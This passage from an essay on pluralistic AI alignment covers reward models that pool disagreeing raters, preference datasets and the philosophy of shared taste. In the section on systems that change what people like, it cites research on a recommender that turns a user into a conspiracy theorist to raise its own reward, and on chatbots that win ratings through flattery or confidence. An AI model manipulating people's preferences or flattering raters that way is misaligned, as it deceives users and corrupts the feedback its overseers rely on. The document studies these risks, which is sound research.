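| Tritone | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives the third the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the fifth to the third. If the developers had left out the tritone, the fifth would have scored highest. So the chord that a system learns to favour can depend on which other chords the developers included.

Pooling ratings is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context acts like random noise that affects all outputs alike, the reward model correctly ranks them by average benefit. But they prove that no method can always recover that ranking from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many comparisons it has.

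The researchers also tested a way to detect hidden context. They used reward models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers. In the Anthropic data they used, raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. With one version of the method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when they mixed the two without labels. The method detected a difference the researchers already knew about, but it would be less useful for finding unknown groups, because inconsistent raters widen the range of scores just as disagreement between raters does.

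The problem remains when developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, also follows Borda count, according to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025).

Developers also cannot work out which groups of raters exist if each rater compares only one pair. Suppose half the raters in one population rank three chords fifth, third, tritone, and half rank them in reverse. In another population, half rank them third, fifth, tritone, and half the reverse. Every pair splits 50:50 in both populations. If raters ranked all three chords, the difference would be obvious, because everyone's middle choice is the third in one population and the fifth in the other. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least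 three outputs. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also describes work calling for richer feedback than two-way choices.

Choices between two outputs can't determine how widely opinions vary, either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that doubling every output's average score and the spread around it leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. It proposes adding information on whether each output passes fixed thresholds. Other methods, such as *MiCRo* (2025), replace the single reward model with several.

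When an AI system learns from people's comparisons, the satisfaction lost depends on how much their preferences differ. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, estimated this loss from people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and trained a method that ignored which groups people belonged to. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix of coffees would have given 28% more satisfaction than the mix the method chose. When the method took groups into account, the figure was 8%. These losses are moderate, but *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that standard training on comparisons can lose far more in the worst case, and that the loss has no upper limit for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare.

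### What people in five countries chose

Researchers at Meta surveyed 15,000 people to measure how much they disagree about chatbot answers (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026). The survey included nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for help with a wedding toast, and chose among four answers.

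Most of the requests tested one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. One is between traditional and secular values. The other is between "survival" values, which emphasise security, and "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. Each request had four answers. Two leaned towards opposite sides of the contrast, one was balanced and one was a language model's default. The researchers gave each person a score from 0 to 1 on both contrasts. They then had 21 language models answer the same requests and scored the models similarly, using another model as the judge.

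People's scores were spread widely around the middle in every country, but almost all of the models' English answers fell in the secular, self-expression corner. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each contrast and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. They found that only 41% did, and they conclude that all 21 models serve the same 41% of preferences.

The similarity among the models is well supported, but the 41% is less certain. The main analysis excluded every choice of the default answer because including it would have unbalanced the options. This also removed the cases where people liked what a model would have said anyway. Some of the spread among people is probably noise. Each person answered about 14 requests on the two contrasts, or seven on each if evenly divided. Someone who picked at random among the three non-default answers would typically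 land about 0.15 from the middle of each scale. Single answers can't show how much of the remaining spread is lasting disagreement, as Saravanan's team would predict.

The distributions looked similar across the five countries, although the World Values Survey finds large differences between countries on the same contrasts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday requests don't bring out these differences the way questions about God or abortion do. Most of the variation was between people in the same country, as with feelings about songs.

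The similarity of the models also limits what raters can reveal about their preferences, because raters usually choose only among answers that a model has produced. On average, a set of four answers produced in the usual way included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

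The researchers used this technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, first released in July 2025. It now has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, and the dataset records which rater made each choice. An earlier dataset from Anthropic has 169,352 comparisons by 115 people and doesn't separate their answers by person. Unlike the survey sample, the Community Alignment raters are not representative. Most had completed higher education, and 69% of those in India were men.

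### Preferences written by language models

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of about 500,000 comparisons based on 2,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey or its European counterpart, with 100 people from each of 20 countries. Language models read each person's answers and wrote realistic requests, each with one reply the person should prefer and one they should reject. Nobody in the survey saw these replies, so the comparisons are the models' guesses about what people with those values would choose.

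The synthetic comparisons preserve differences between countries. A simple program could identify which of five countries a person came from 89.4% of the time using the original survey answers and 78.0% of the time using the synthetic comparisons, compared with 20% for random guessing. This is compatible with the small differences between countries in Meta's survey, because the topics here were more contentious and a program can combine many answers that each reveal little about where someone lives.

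Training lost much of this information, so a chatbot can make countries look more alike than they do in its training data. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of a language model for each of the five countries. Each version's answers moved closer to its country's values as measured by an independent study, reducing the error by 16 to 28%. But the five versions remained so similar that they kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries, compared with 30% for a different training method.

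### Whose taste trained a judge of beauty

Developers of image generators use similar models to score beauty. One of the most influential, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor from the non-profit LAION, estimates how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. Its scores determined which images went into a dataset used to train the first versions of Stable Diffusion. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings used to train the predictor.

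| Training images | Number | Who rated them | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries on an English-language photo contest site, 2002–2012 | 255,530 | Users of the site | 210 |
| AI-generated images | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| Images with text, such as logos | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

The 50 most active enthusiasts supplied 87% of the ratings of AI-generated images. LAION's founder built the predictor alone and chose between designs partly by his own taste. He also trained it on average scores, so a picture that half the voters loved and half hated counted the same as one that everyone found mediocre. The contest data included the full range of votes, which showed that voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs.

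Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but none of the museum's 6,191 images of art from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. The researchers interpret this as a reflection of Western taste.

However, the type of object probably explains much of the result. European sculpture and decorative arts had a median score of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas, and only one of 37,709 images reached the threshold. The predictor seems to score flat, realistic pictures higher than photographs of objects. Its scores showed the same bias within a collection of mostly Western paintings, where 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, including Paris street scenes,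 reached 6.5, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso. This is consistent with a model trained mainly on photographs. Researchers would need ratings from people in Africa to find out whether it scores African art wrongly by African standards.

### Agreement without a cause

Developers could solve many of these problems by collecting better data. If they recorded who gave each rating, repeated questions, asked for rankings and offered a "no preference" option, they could learn quite precisely who prefers what, but not the reasons for those preferences.

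If people choose a fifth over a tritone 80% of the time, the two intervals' scores differ by 1.39, whether people were born with the preference or learned it from the same songs. More comparisons would make the estimate of that difference more precise but wouldn't show where the preference came from.

Like researchers studying consonance, developers would need raters who differ in known ways in what they have heard, seen or read. Community Alignment records raters' age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics, but these are poor substitutes for a record of that exposure. All its raters needed some English to follow the instructions, which excluded many of the people with the least exposure to English-language culture.

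## Rules for deciding which preferences to treat as shared

A developer who knows exactly who prefers what still has to decide what the system should do when people disagree. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims:

- Overton pluralism means presenting every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable.
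- Steerable pluralism means faithfully following whichever perspective the user specifies, such as a culture, a philosophy or a set of values.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 30% of people would choose an answer, the model should give it 30% of the time.

Each aim has weaknesses. A system that presents every view can create a false balance between strong and weak ones. Someone has to decide which perspectives a steerable system may follow, and broad labels such as a nationality can lead to stereotyping. A system that matches frequencies will also express harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and it isn't obvious which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

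Sorensen and colleagues distinguish questions that have a "correct" answer, meaning one that can be verified or that the overwhelming majority of people "across various backgrounds" would accept. The statement "consonant chords are more pleasant" probably passes that test if we count people, because those without the preference may be a tiny share of the world's population, but it is less clear that it passes if we count backgrounds, because the Tsimane' do not share the preference. A system that treated the statement as correct would never mention this exception.

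### One request, three answers

Suppose an organiser asks a music-writing system for music that everyone at an international event will find pleasant.

A system built for Overton pluralism might offer smooth choral harmony, an unaccompanied solo song and a Lithuanian *Sutartinė*, and explain who enjoys each. This would help the organiser choose, but the guests will all hear the same piece. A steerable system needs a perspective to follow, and "everyone" isn't a single perspective. If the organiser chose the perspective of *Sutartinės* singers, the system would write clashing seconds that many other guests would dislike.

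The distributional answer is the strangest because it counts inconsistent and indifferent choices as a minority taste. In the earlier example, most raters usually chose the consonant chord and the rest were indifferent, which meant the dissonant chord was chosen 23% of the time. A system that matched this frequency would make nearly a quarter of its chords dissonant, although neither group prefers them.

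The organiser wants music that no group dislikes. Wu and Bodhwani treat this kind of broad agreement as a separate goal, which may be worthwhile but doesn't preserve disagreement. The listening experiments suggest that smooth, consonant music would meet the organiser's aim. Americans like it, the Tsimane' don't mind it, and even the *Sutartinės* singers gave a fifth a higher rating than their own rough interval. So the system can choose consonant music for everyone without assuming that everyone prefers it.

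### Whose preferences count

Each aim also needs a reference, the people whose preferences determine whether the system has succeeded. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup defined by characteristics such as age or religion. The reference can change the answer even when the aim stays the same. For example, the Tsimane' are a tiny share of the population if the organiser's reference is humanity, but a fifth of it if the reference is a guest list of 50 that includes ten Tsimane'.

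Wu and Bodhwani searched for studies, public by mid-October 2026, that specified both an aim and a reference made up of real people. They found 29, and counted a study more than once if it covered several combinations.

| Aim | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The steerable cell is empty partly because of how the studies were classified, since general instructions to follow a perspective often don't refer to any measured population. The two empty Overton cells matter more here. To fill them, researchers would have to ask several groups separately which answers to a contested question they consider defensible. Wu and Bodhwani propose a benchmark that does this. Unlike most existing studies, it would show which views have support in many groups and which in only one.

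A good fit to a whole population says little about the groups in it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that gets two groups backwards, the fit can be measured with the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of people who choose option $y$, and $Q(y)$ is the share of model answers that give it. For both groups together, people and model both split 50:50, so the distance is 0. Within each group it is $\tfrac12(|0.8-0.2|+|0.2-0.8|)=0.6$, where 1 would mean no overlap. Even when the distance within a group is small, the model can leave out an answer that some people prefer. If people divide 70:20:10 among three answers and a model divides 70:30:0, the distance is 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten prefers.

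Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, found a similar problem in real models. They had four language models answer surveys as simulated residents of up to six countries. They measured how far each country's answers were from the average across all the countries, and divided this by the same measure for real people. A score of 100% means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. A lower score means the model understates the differences, and a higher score means it exaggerates them.

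When the instructions gave only a person's country, the scores ranged from 184% to 501%. When they gave a detailed profile drawn from a fixed list of traits, the scores fell to between 14% and 59%. The profiles didn't take the country into account, so the flattening may come from their design rather than from the models. Yet by one standard measure of error, the detailed profiles gave the most accurate answers in seven of eight comparisons. Real differences between countries were small compared with the models' other mistakes. A model that gave every country the same average answers, but made no other mistakes, would have less than a tenth of the typical model's error.

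Another limitation of the score is that it measures the size of the differences but not their direction, so a model that swapped two countries' opinions would score the same as one that got them right.

### Letting the data decide how far groups differ

Developers don't have to choose between one set of preferences for everyone and a separate set for each group. Partial pooling estimates each group's preference as a compromise between the group's own average, $\bar y_g$, and the average of all groups, $\bar y$:

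$$\hat\theta_g=w_g\,\bar y_g+(1-w_g)\,\bar y,\qquad w_g=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_g}$$

The weight on the group's own data, $w_g$, depends on the variance between groups ($\tau^2$), the variance among individuals within a group ($\sigma^2$) and the number of people sampled from the group ($n_g$). The more the groups differ, or the larger the group's sample, the closer the estimate is to the group's own average rather than everyone else's.

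Suppose the between-group variance is 0.1 and the individual variance is 1. With 10 people from a group, the weight is $0.1/(0.1+0.1)=0.5$. With 100 people, it is $0.1/(0.1+0.01)\approx 0.91$.

Pulling each group's estimate toward the average across groups works badly for small, unusual groups. Suppose that groups on average prefer consonant chords by one point, and that ten people from an indifferent group show no preference. The estimate for their group is then half a point, and a system that relies on it would treat them as liking consonance half as much as the average group.

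The problem gets worse as such groups become rarer. In the earlier example, where 99 of 100 groups share a one-point preference and one is indifferent, the between-group variance is only 0.0099. The table gives the indifferent group's estimated preference in both cases, assuming its sample average is exactly zero.

| People sampled | Estimate when between-group variance is 0.1 | Estimate when it is 0.0099 |
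|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

A developer would need about ten times as many people from the indifferent group in the second case. Nearly all the other groups are alike, so the formula treats large differences from the average as probable noise.

Partial pooling is still a good idea for most groups. Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, describe the trade-off for economists who combine studies from different places. Pooling reduces the random error in each group's estimate but adds a bias towards the centre. With ten people and the first set of variances, the expected squared error of a group's own average is 0.1. The pooled estimate has an expected squared error of

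$$0.5^2\times 0.1+0.5^2\,d^2=0.025+0.25\,d^2$$

where $d$ is the distance between the group's true preference and the overall average. For a group at a typical distance ($d^2=0.1$), pooling halves the error. For a group a full point away, it nearly triples it, from 0.1 to 0.275. Pooling helps any group less than about 0.55 points from the average, which would be about 92% of groups if their true preferences follow a bell curve.

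In Fairall and Glinnan's model, small samples also count for less in the overall average, so a small group has less influence on the number its estimate moves towards. They recommend reporting how the estimates change with the strength of pooling, instead of choosing one setting. For a preference that might be universal, a developer could check whether an unusual group still looks unusual with weak pooling, and then sample more people from it.

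Developers can pool individual raters in the same way. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied the method to 1,394 people who had scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. When predicting a person's scores, a correction common to all raters left a typical error of 25.5 points. Fitting each person separately reduced the error to 23.7, and partial pooling reduced it to 23.3, so most of the improvement came from treating people as individuals. The method did not improve predictions of which of two answers a person would prefer, because it adjusts the level and spread of each person's scores without changing the order of the answers.

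Raj also tested whether demographic labels could replace data on individuals. Of six characteristics, including age, region and politics, only gender was reliably associated with any of the corrections, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in how high people scored. This is a good reason not to infer people's scoring habits from their demographic group, but scoring habits are not the same as values.

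Developers pool people's preferences even when they don't intend to. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026), every method that estimates individual preferences from a few choices moves the estimates towards something shared. With some newer methods, analysts can't see which way a particular person's estimate has moved. Someone with unusual tastes might then get ordinary recommendations, and nobody could tell whether they came from that person's data or everyone else's.

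### Tests from perception research

A formula can only detect differences that are present in the data. Perception researchers have developed several ways to collect more informative data, most of which could also be used in AI. The applications to AI below are inferences, except where a named work recommends them.

Developers could start by choosing raters by what they have been exposed to rather than by nationality. Harrison and Pearce report that Japanese listeners judge consonance much as Western listeners do, while Indian listeners differ considerably. A developer with raters only in Chicago and Tokyo might therefore conclude that the preference is universal. Recruiting students in more countries wouldn't necessarily help. In the rhythm study by Jacoby and colleagues, students in different countries had more similar results than other participants did, even when the researchers compared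 only people aged 20 to 40. The students also reported more similar listening habits.

For chatbots, the equivalent of Western music might be English-language media or the output of other chatbots. Developers could ask raters how much of each they read and watch, as fieldworkers asked the Tsimane' about towns, radio and church. They could then compare raters with high and low exposure within the same country.

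Control items help distinguish indifference from confusion, as the laughs and gasps did for McPherson and colleagues. A chatbot study could include a pair of answers in which one is gibberish. If a group doesn't prefer the sensible answer, its other choices mean little. To check models in a similar way, Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which groups barely differ. A model that answers those questions differently for each group is probably relying on stereotypes.

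A finding of no preference should also come with an estimate of how large a preference the study could have missed. Harrison and Pearce describe an experiment in which people with amusia, a lifelong difficulty with music, showed no dislike of dissonant chords. A later study found that they did have a small but reliable preference for consonance.

Developers can also ask about perception and liking separately. If raters choose a formal and an informal reply equally often, they may not have noticed the difference, or they may have noticed and not cared. Asking some of them which reply is more formal would settle it. This matters because people who haven't noticed the difference may develop a preference once they do, while people who have noticed and don't care are content with either reply.

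Comparisons between chatbot answers, like rankings of smells, don't show how much people like any of the options. To find out, developers could ask raters whether they would want either answer at all.

Raters can't choose an answer that nobody shows them, so apparent agreement may come from a narrow set of options. Zhang and colleagues tested whether more varied options help when teaching models traditional, secular, survival and self-expression values. All four training methods they tried did poorly with ordinary answers, even answers from 21 different models. The methods did much better with answers from a single model that the researchers had asked for a diverse set, because those answers covered a wider range of values.

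Finally, developers could retest the same raters after they have used a system for months. If raters agree more as they use it more, some of the agreement may come from the system.

### When the system changes what people like

Most alignment methods treat preferences as fixed, so developers measure them and then train a system to satisfy them. But a widely used system can change what people like, and developers may then measure agreement that the system created.

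If 60% of listeners prefer smooth chords and 40% prefer rough ones, a popular music service might play only smooth chords. If a fifth of the listeners who still prefer rough chords then changed their minds each year, their share after five years would be $0.4\times 0.8^5\approx 0.13$, and a survey would find that 87% prefer smooth chords. If the service had played only rough chords and listeners had changed their minds at the same rate, about 80% would now prefer rough chords.

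Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study systems that can change the preferences by which people judge them. In one of their examples, a recommender can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one scores −100 by his current preferences but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. A system that maximises the total will recommend conspiracy theories if it plans at least three steps ahead.

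Using only Bob's original preferences would avoid that result, but if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the developers measure his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again may not help, because if the system has kept him in one state of mind, he may ask for more of the same content.

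Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences a system should serve, and find a flaw in each.

| Preferences the system serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | The system can ignore what the person wanted before |
| Those the person had at the start | Lock-in, and possibly a person who is unhappy with the result |
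| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on them, and may still influence people |
| Those at each moment, as long as the system doesn't influence them | There may be almost nothing the system can do |
| The person's immediate reaction only | The system is less capable, and clickbait still pays off |
| One set that developers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set |
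| All those the person could come to have, none of which may rate the system worse than no system | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Carroll and colleagues think standard training on human ratings may resemble the case in the second row, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A chatbot can then get high ratings by winning them over with flattery or confidence.

These eight answers concern one person at different times, but some of them also suggest how to treat a preference that a whole population shares. Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence by comparing how preferences change with the system to how they would have changed without it. A music service could estimate its influence by giving some randomly chosen listeners access a year later than others. If the two groups' tastes diverge, the service should not count the extra agreement among its users as evidence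 of a universal preference. But the comparison gets harder as a system spreads, because people who don't use it still hear what their friends play.

### Has AI made people more alike?

A good deal of evidence now suggests that AI makes people's work more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of writing at a computing conference, reviews several experiments. In one, people who wrote essays with a chatbot-style model produced less varied arguments as a group. In another, access to a model's ideas made individual stories better but more like one another. An analysis of 880,000 texts also found that writing had become more uniform, though its core content had not changed.

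This last result suggests that people may adopt a model's wording without adopting its ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, tested this on code submitted to the contest site Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. The wording of the code became more alike, but Burtch found no evidence that contestants' approaches to the problems had converged. Contestants did increasingly use 42 as the starting value for random numbers. Programmers already favoured 42 because of a joke in a comic novel, so AI may have spread an existing habit, much as McBride's feedback loop could turn a slight musical bias into a common practice.

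Simulations suggest that a recommender system's design affects how alike its users become. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), two of six algorithms made users' purchases much more alike, two made them moderately more alike, and two did not make them more alike. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) used language models to simulate users. Every recommender narrowed the range of what users saw, but generative recommenders generally narrowed it less than traditional ones and kept users more distinct. Both results depend on assumptions about how users respond to recommendations, and real people may respond differently.

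Similar output does not by itself show similar taste, because people may accept a suggested sentence to save time and still prefer their own style when they read. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research on cultural "lock-in", in which models' outputs reinforce their own tendencies over time, and argues that AI may gradually narrow how people communicate. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), which concerns the Hakka language, is more cautious. It treats findings of convergence as evidence of a plausible mechanism, not as proof that AI is causing minority languages to decline.

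That caution seems right for preferences too. The experiments on writing make it likely that AI can produce agreement, but they don't show how much of people's current agreement comes from AI. Developers would need to record what people like before and after they use a system, not just what they write with it.

### The costs of being wrong

A developer can mistake a local preference for a universal one, or a universal preference for a local one. Chae and colleagues' results suggest that models are prone to both errors, since the same model could understate or exaggerate differences between countries, depending on its instructions.

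Wrongly treating a preference as universal does little harm if the people who don't share it are indifferent, and much more if they strongly want something else, as in the Pell Grant example. The mistake can also be hard to detect, because a system that offers everyone the same thing collects no data on what else they would have chosen, and some of them may come to like what they get.

Treating a shared preference as specific to one culture also causes problems. A developer who assumed that only Westerners dislike roughness might use harsh alert sounds elsewhere, even though the Tsimane' dislike roughness too. Modeling each group's preferences separately also requires more data, and without it the system may fall back on stereotypes.

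The two costs determine how sure a developer should be before treating a preference as shared. Let $p$ be the probability that it is shared, $C_1$ the cost of wrongly treating it as universal and $C_2$ the cost of wrongly treating it as local. Treating it as shared has the lower expected cost when $(1-p)\,C_1<p\,C_2$, which means

$$p>\frac{C_1}{C_1+C_2}$$

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the developer should be more than 50% sure that the preference is universal. If wrongly treating it as universal is nine times as harmful as the opposite mistake, the threshold rises to 90%, and if it is a ninth as harmful, the threshold falls to 10%. The threshold is low for the music at the event. It could be very high for advice on religion or medical treatment, where the probability is also harder to estimate. The formula doesn't determine how to measure harm or whose losses matter most, which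 depends partly on whether a preference has any moral authority because it is universal.

The formula also leaves out what the system will learn later. Offering everyone a varied choice lets a system discover whether groups differ, which it can't do if it offers only one thing. This is a reason to start with variety when the evidence is weak. But a system that gives each group only what it supposedly likes may create differences between groups and then measure them. Developers could guard against both mistakes by occasionally offering people in every group something the system predicts they won't like, and recording whether they choose it.

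## Whether being universal gives a preference moral weight

A developer could be certain that everyone in the world shares a preference and still have to decide whether an AI system should act on it. Many people would find the answer obvious. When preferences differ, a system has to favour some people over others, but when everyone wants the same thing, it can provide it without imposing on anybody. The argument has two premises:

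1. A system that acts on a preference everyone shares imposes on nobody.
2. If a system imposes on nobody, its developers need no further justification for what it does.

AI researchers sometimes rely on a formal relative of this argument, a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that the theorem assumes unanimity, meaning that if every person prefers one outcome to another, the system must prefer it too. If people share the same beliefs, and they and the system all follow the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, the system has to rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

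$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x)$$

Here $U_i(x)$ is how much person $i$ values outcome $x$, and $w_i$ is the weight that person receives. When everyone agrees, any positive weights give the same answer. If even one person disagrees, the answer can depend on the weights, and unanimity doesn't determine what the weights should be.

### Does a shared preference impose on anyone?

The first premise is true of consonant music at the international event, where some guests like it and the others don't mind, but it is false of many other shared preferences, because people can want the same kind of thing without wanting the same outcome. If all parents want their own child to get the last place at a good school, no system can satisfy that preference for more than one family. Similarly, if everyone favours their own group, the result is conflict.

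A preference described as universal is also usually one shared by everyone surveyed, which leaves out young children, animals and people not yet born. If all living adults preferred to use up a resource, a system that helped them do so would still impose the loss on later generations.

The second premise depends on people's preferences being a good guide to what they should have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who pointed out that people adapt their preferences to what is available. Someone with few opportunities may stop wanting more, and then won't complain about a system that gives them exactly what they ask for. A pattern can even hold worldwide for a bad reason, as the predominance of all-male performances in the Garland recordings probably does.

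People also reject some of their own widespread preferences when they think about them. Many favour members of their own group, or assume that good-looking people are more capable. An employer who noticed either bias in a hiring decision would not defend it by saying that everyone has it.

A preference can also have moral weight without being universal. In the mid-eighteenth century, slavery was legal across much of the world, and organised opposition came mainly from small groups such as the Quakers. A survey of free adults at the time would have found that abolitionism was a local opinion. Such a survey should include enslaved people, but even then it might not have found a majority for abolition, because someone can object to their own enslavement without rejecting slavery as an institution. Today many people think slavery was wrong then too, including in places where nobody in power objected,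 and they don't think its wrongness depends on what a survey would have found.

### Hume and Kant on shared taste

Philosophers debated what agreement proves long before anyone surveyed taste. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume started from two beliefs that most people seem to hold at once. One is that arguing about taste is pointless, because a feeling can't be mistaken. The other is that some judgements of taste are absurd, such as ranking the minor poet John Ogilby alongside Milton.

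Hume's solution was that people share the same basic principles of taste but few of them judge well. He therefore gave no authority to the majority and took as the standard the joint verdict of good critics, who have good sense, fine perception, practice, a wide range of comparisons and no prejudice. He likens them to two men in a story from *Don Quixote* who taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

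It is hard to say who would count as a good judge of a tritone. Hume might discount the indifference of Tsimane' listeners because they have had little practice with harmony. He would then also have to discount the dislike of Americans who have had little practice with the clashing seconds of *Sutartinės*. He also allowed for blameless differences due to temperament or local custom, such as preferring the love poet Ovid at twenty and the more reflective Horace at forty. The Tsimane' fuse consonant notes much as Americans do, so their indifference looks more like a blameless difference than a failure of perception.

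Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), gave actual agreement even less authority. He distinguished the agreeable from the beautiful. A man who enjoys Canary wine should say only that it is agreeable to him, but if he calls a building beautiful, he "demands the same delight from others". He doesn't base this demand on how often others have agreed with him, or on "a collection of votes". Kant adds that a hundred people praising a poem can make a reader doubt his own taste but can't prove that the poem is beautiful.

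Kant also describes a host who knows how to please every guest. People say that such a host has taste, but Kant calls the host's rules general rather than universal because they come from experience of what guests like. The organiser of the international event and a developer with a reward model also rely on experience of what people like, so their rules are general too. Even if every person on Earth preferred fifths to tritones, Kant would count this only as a general rule about what people find agreeable.

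A chord may not be the right kind of thing to judge as beautiful. Kant thought a single tone could be beautiful only if the mind notices the regularity of its vibrations as well as feeling their effect, and that the proper object of taste in music is the composition. According to *Kant's Theory of Music*, he also thought that the emotions music arouses seem universal but have no legitimate claim to universality, because they come from association. The high correlations between countries' feelings about songs would not have convinced him that those feelings have such a claim.

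### Do people think beauty has right answers?

Hume and Kant both thought that ordinary people treat some judgements of beauty as better than others. *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* (Cova, Olivola and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 2,392 people in 19 countries. Each person described something they found very beautiful, imagined meeting someone who didn't find it beautiful at all, and chose one of three descriptions of the disagreement.

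| Answer | All participants | Region where it was least common | Region where it was most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of you is correct and the other is not | 7% | Europe, 5% | South and Southeast Asia, 22% |
| Both of you are correct | 41% | South America, 25% | East Asia, 54% |
| Neither is correct, and it makes no sense to talk about correctness | 52% | East Asia, 39% | South America, 69% |

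Participants may have thought the question was about whether each person was sincerely reporting a feeling. To check, Cova and colleagues gave 214 Americans a disagreement about either a painting's beauty or whether a distant tower was round. For the tower, 70% said only one person was correct, compared with 13% for the painting. In a further test with 103 people, the speakers said "This painting is beautiful" instead of "I find this painting very beautiful", and the share who said only one was correct rose to 23%. The main survey therefore probably understates how many people think beauty has right answers, but they still seem to be a minority.

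The survey covered no African countries, and the figure for South and Southeast Asia comes from just 200 students in India and Indonesia. Critics also object that people argue about films and paintings as if someone could be right, whatever they say in a questionnaire. Cova and colleagues accept that people may believe this without realising it, but reply that the arguing could have other explanations, such as wanting a friend to see a film differently.

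The results count against theories of beauty that claim the support of common sense, but they don't show that beauty has no right answers. Most people think it has none, but that opinion is open to the same doubts as other widely shared opinions.

### What disagreement and agreement prove

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued against it on the grounds that moral codes vary greatly between societies and periods. He thought the best explanation for this variation is that people come to approve of the way of life they grew up with, not that some societies perceive moral facts that others miss. If he was right, we can explain people's moral beliefs without moral facts.

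Realists have two main replies. The first is that some people are mistaken. People once disagreed about the age of the Earth even though there was a correct answer, and slaveholders had a financial motive for misjudging slavery. The second is that people may apply the same values in different circumstances. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, note that a family struggling to survive in a war zone may live by norms it would not need in a peaceful country. They also describe two friends choosing a restaurant. One wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, but if the first really wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit both.

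Hume noticed that the reverse also happens. Writers in every age praise justice, prudence and truthfulness, but part of this agreement comes from the words themselves, since nobody who understands "prudence" uses it as an insult. Homer's prudent Ulysses lies freely, while his son, in a novel by the French writer Fénelon, risks his life rather than lie. A survey asking people whether they value honesty would not reveal that difference, so researchers would have to ask about particular cases, such as whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient.

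Where people do agree, the agreement is evidence for their belief only if they would have been less likely to agree had the belief been false. In terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{shared})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{shared})}=\frac{P(\text{shared}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{shared}\mid\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

If everyone is four times as likely to share a belief when it is true than when it is false, agreement turns even odds that it is true into 4:1. If something else would have given everyone the belief whether or not it was true, agreement is equally likely in both cases and doesn't change the odds.

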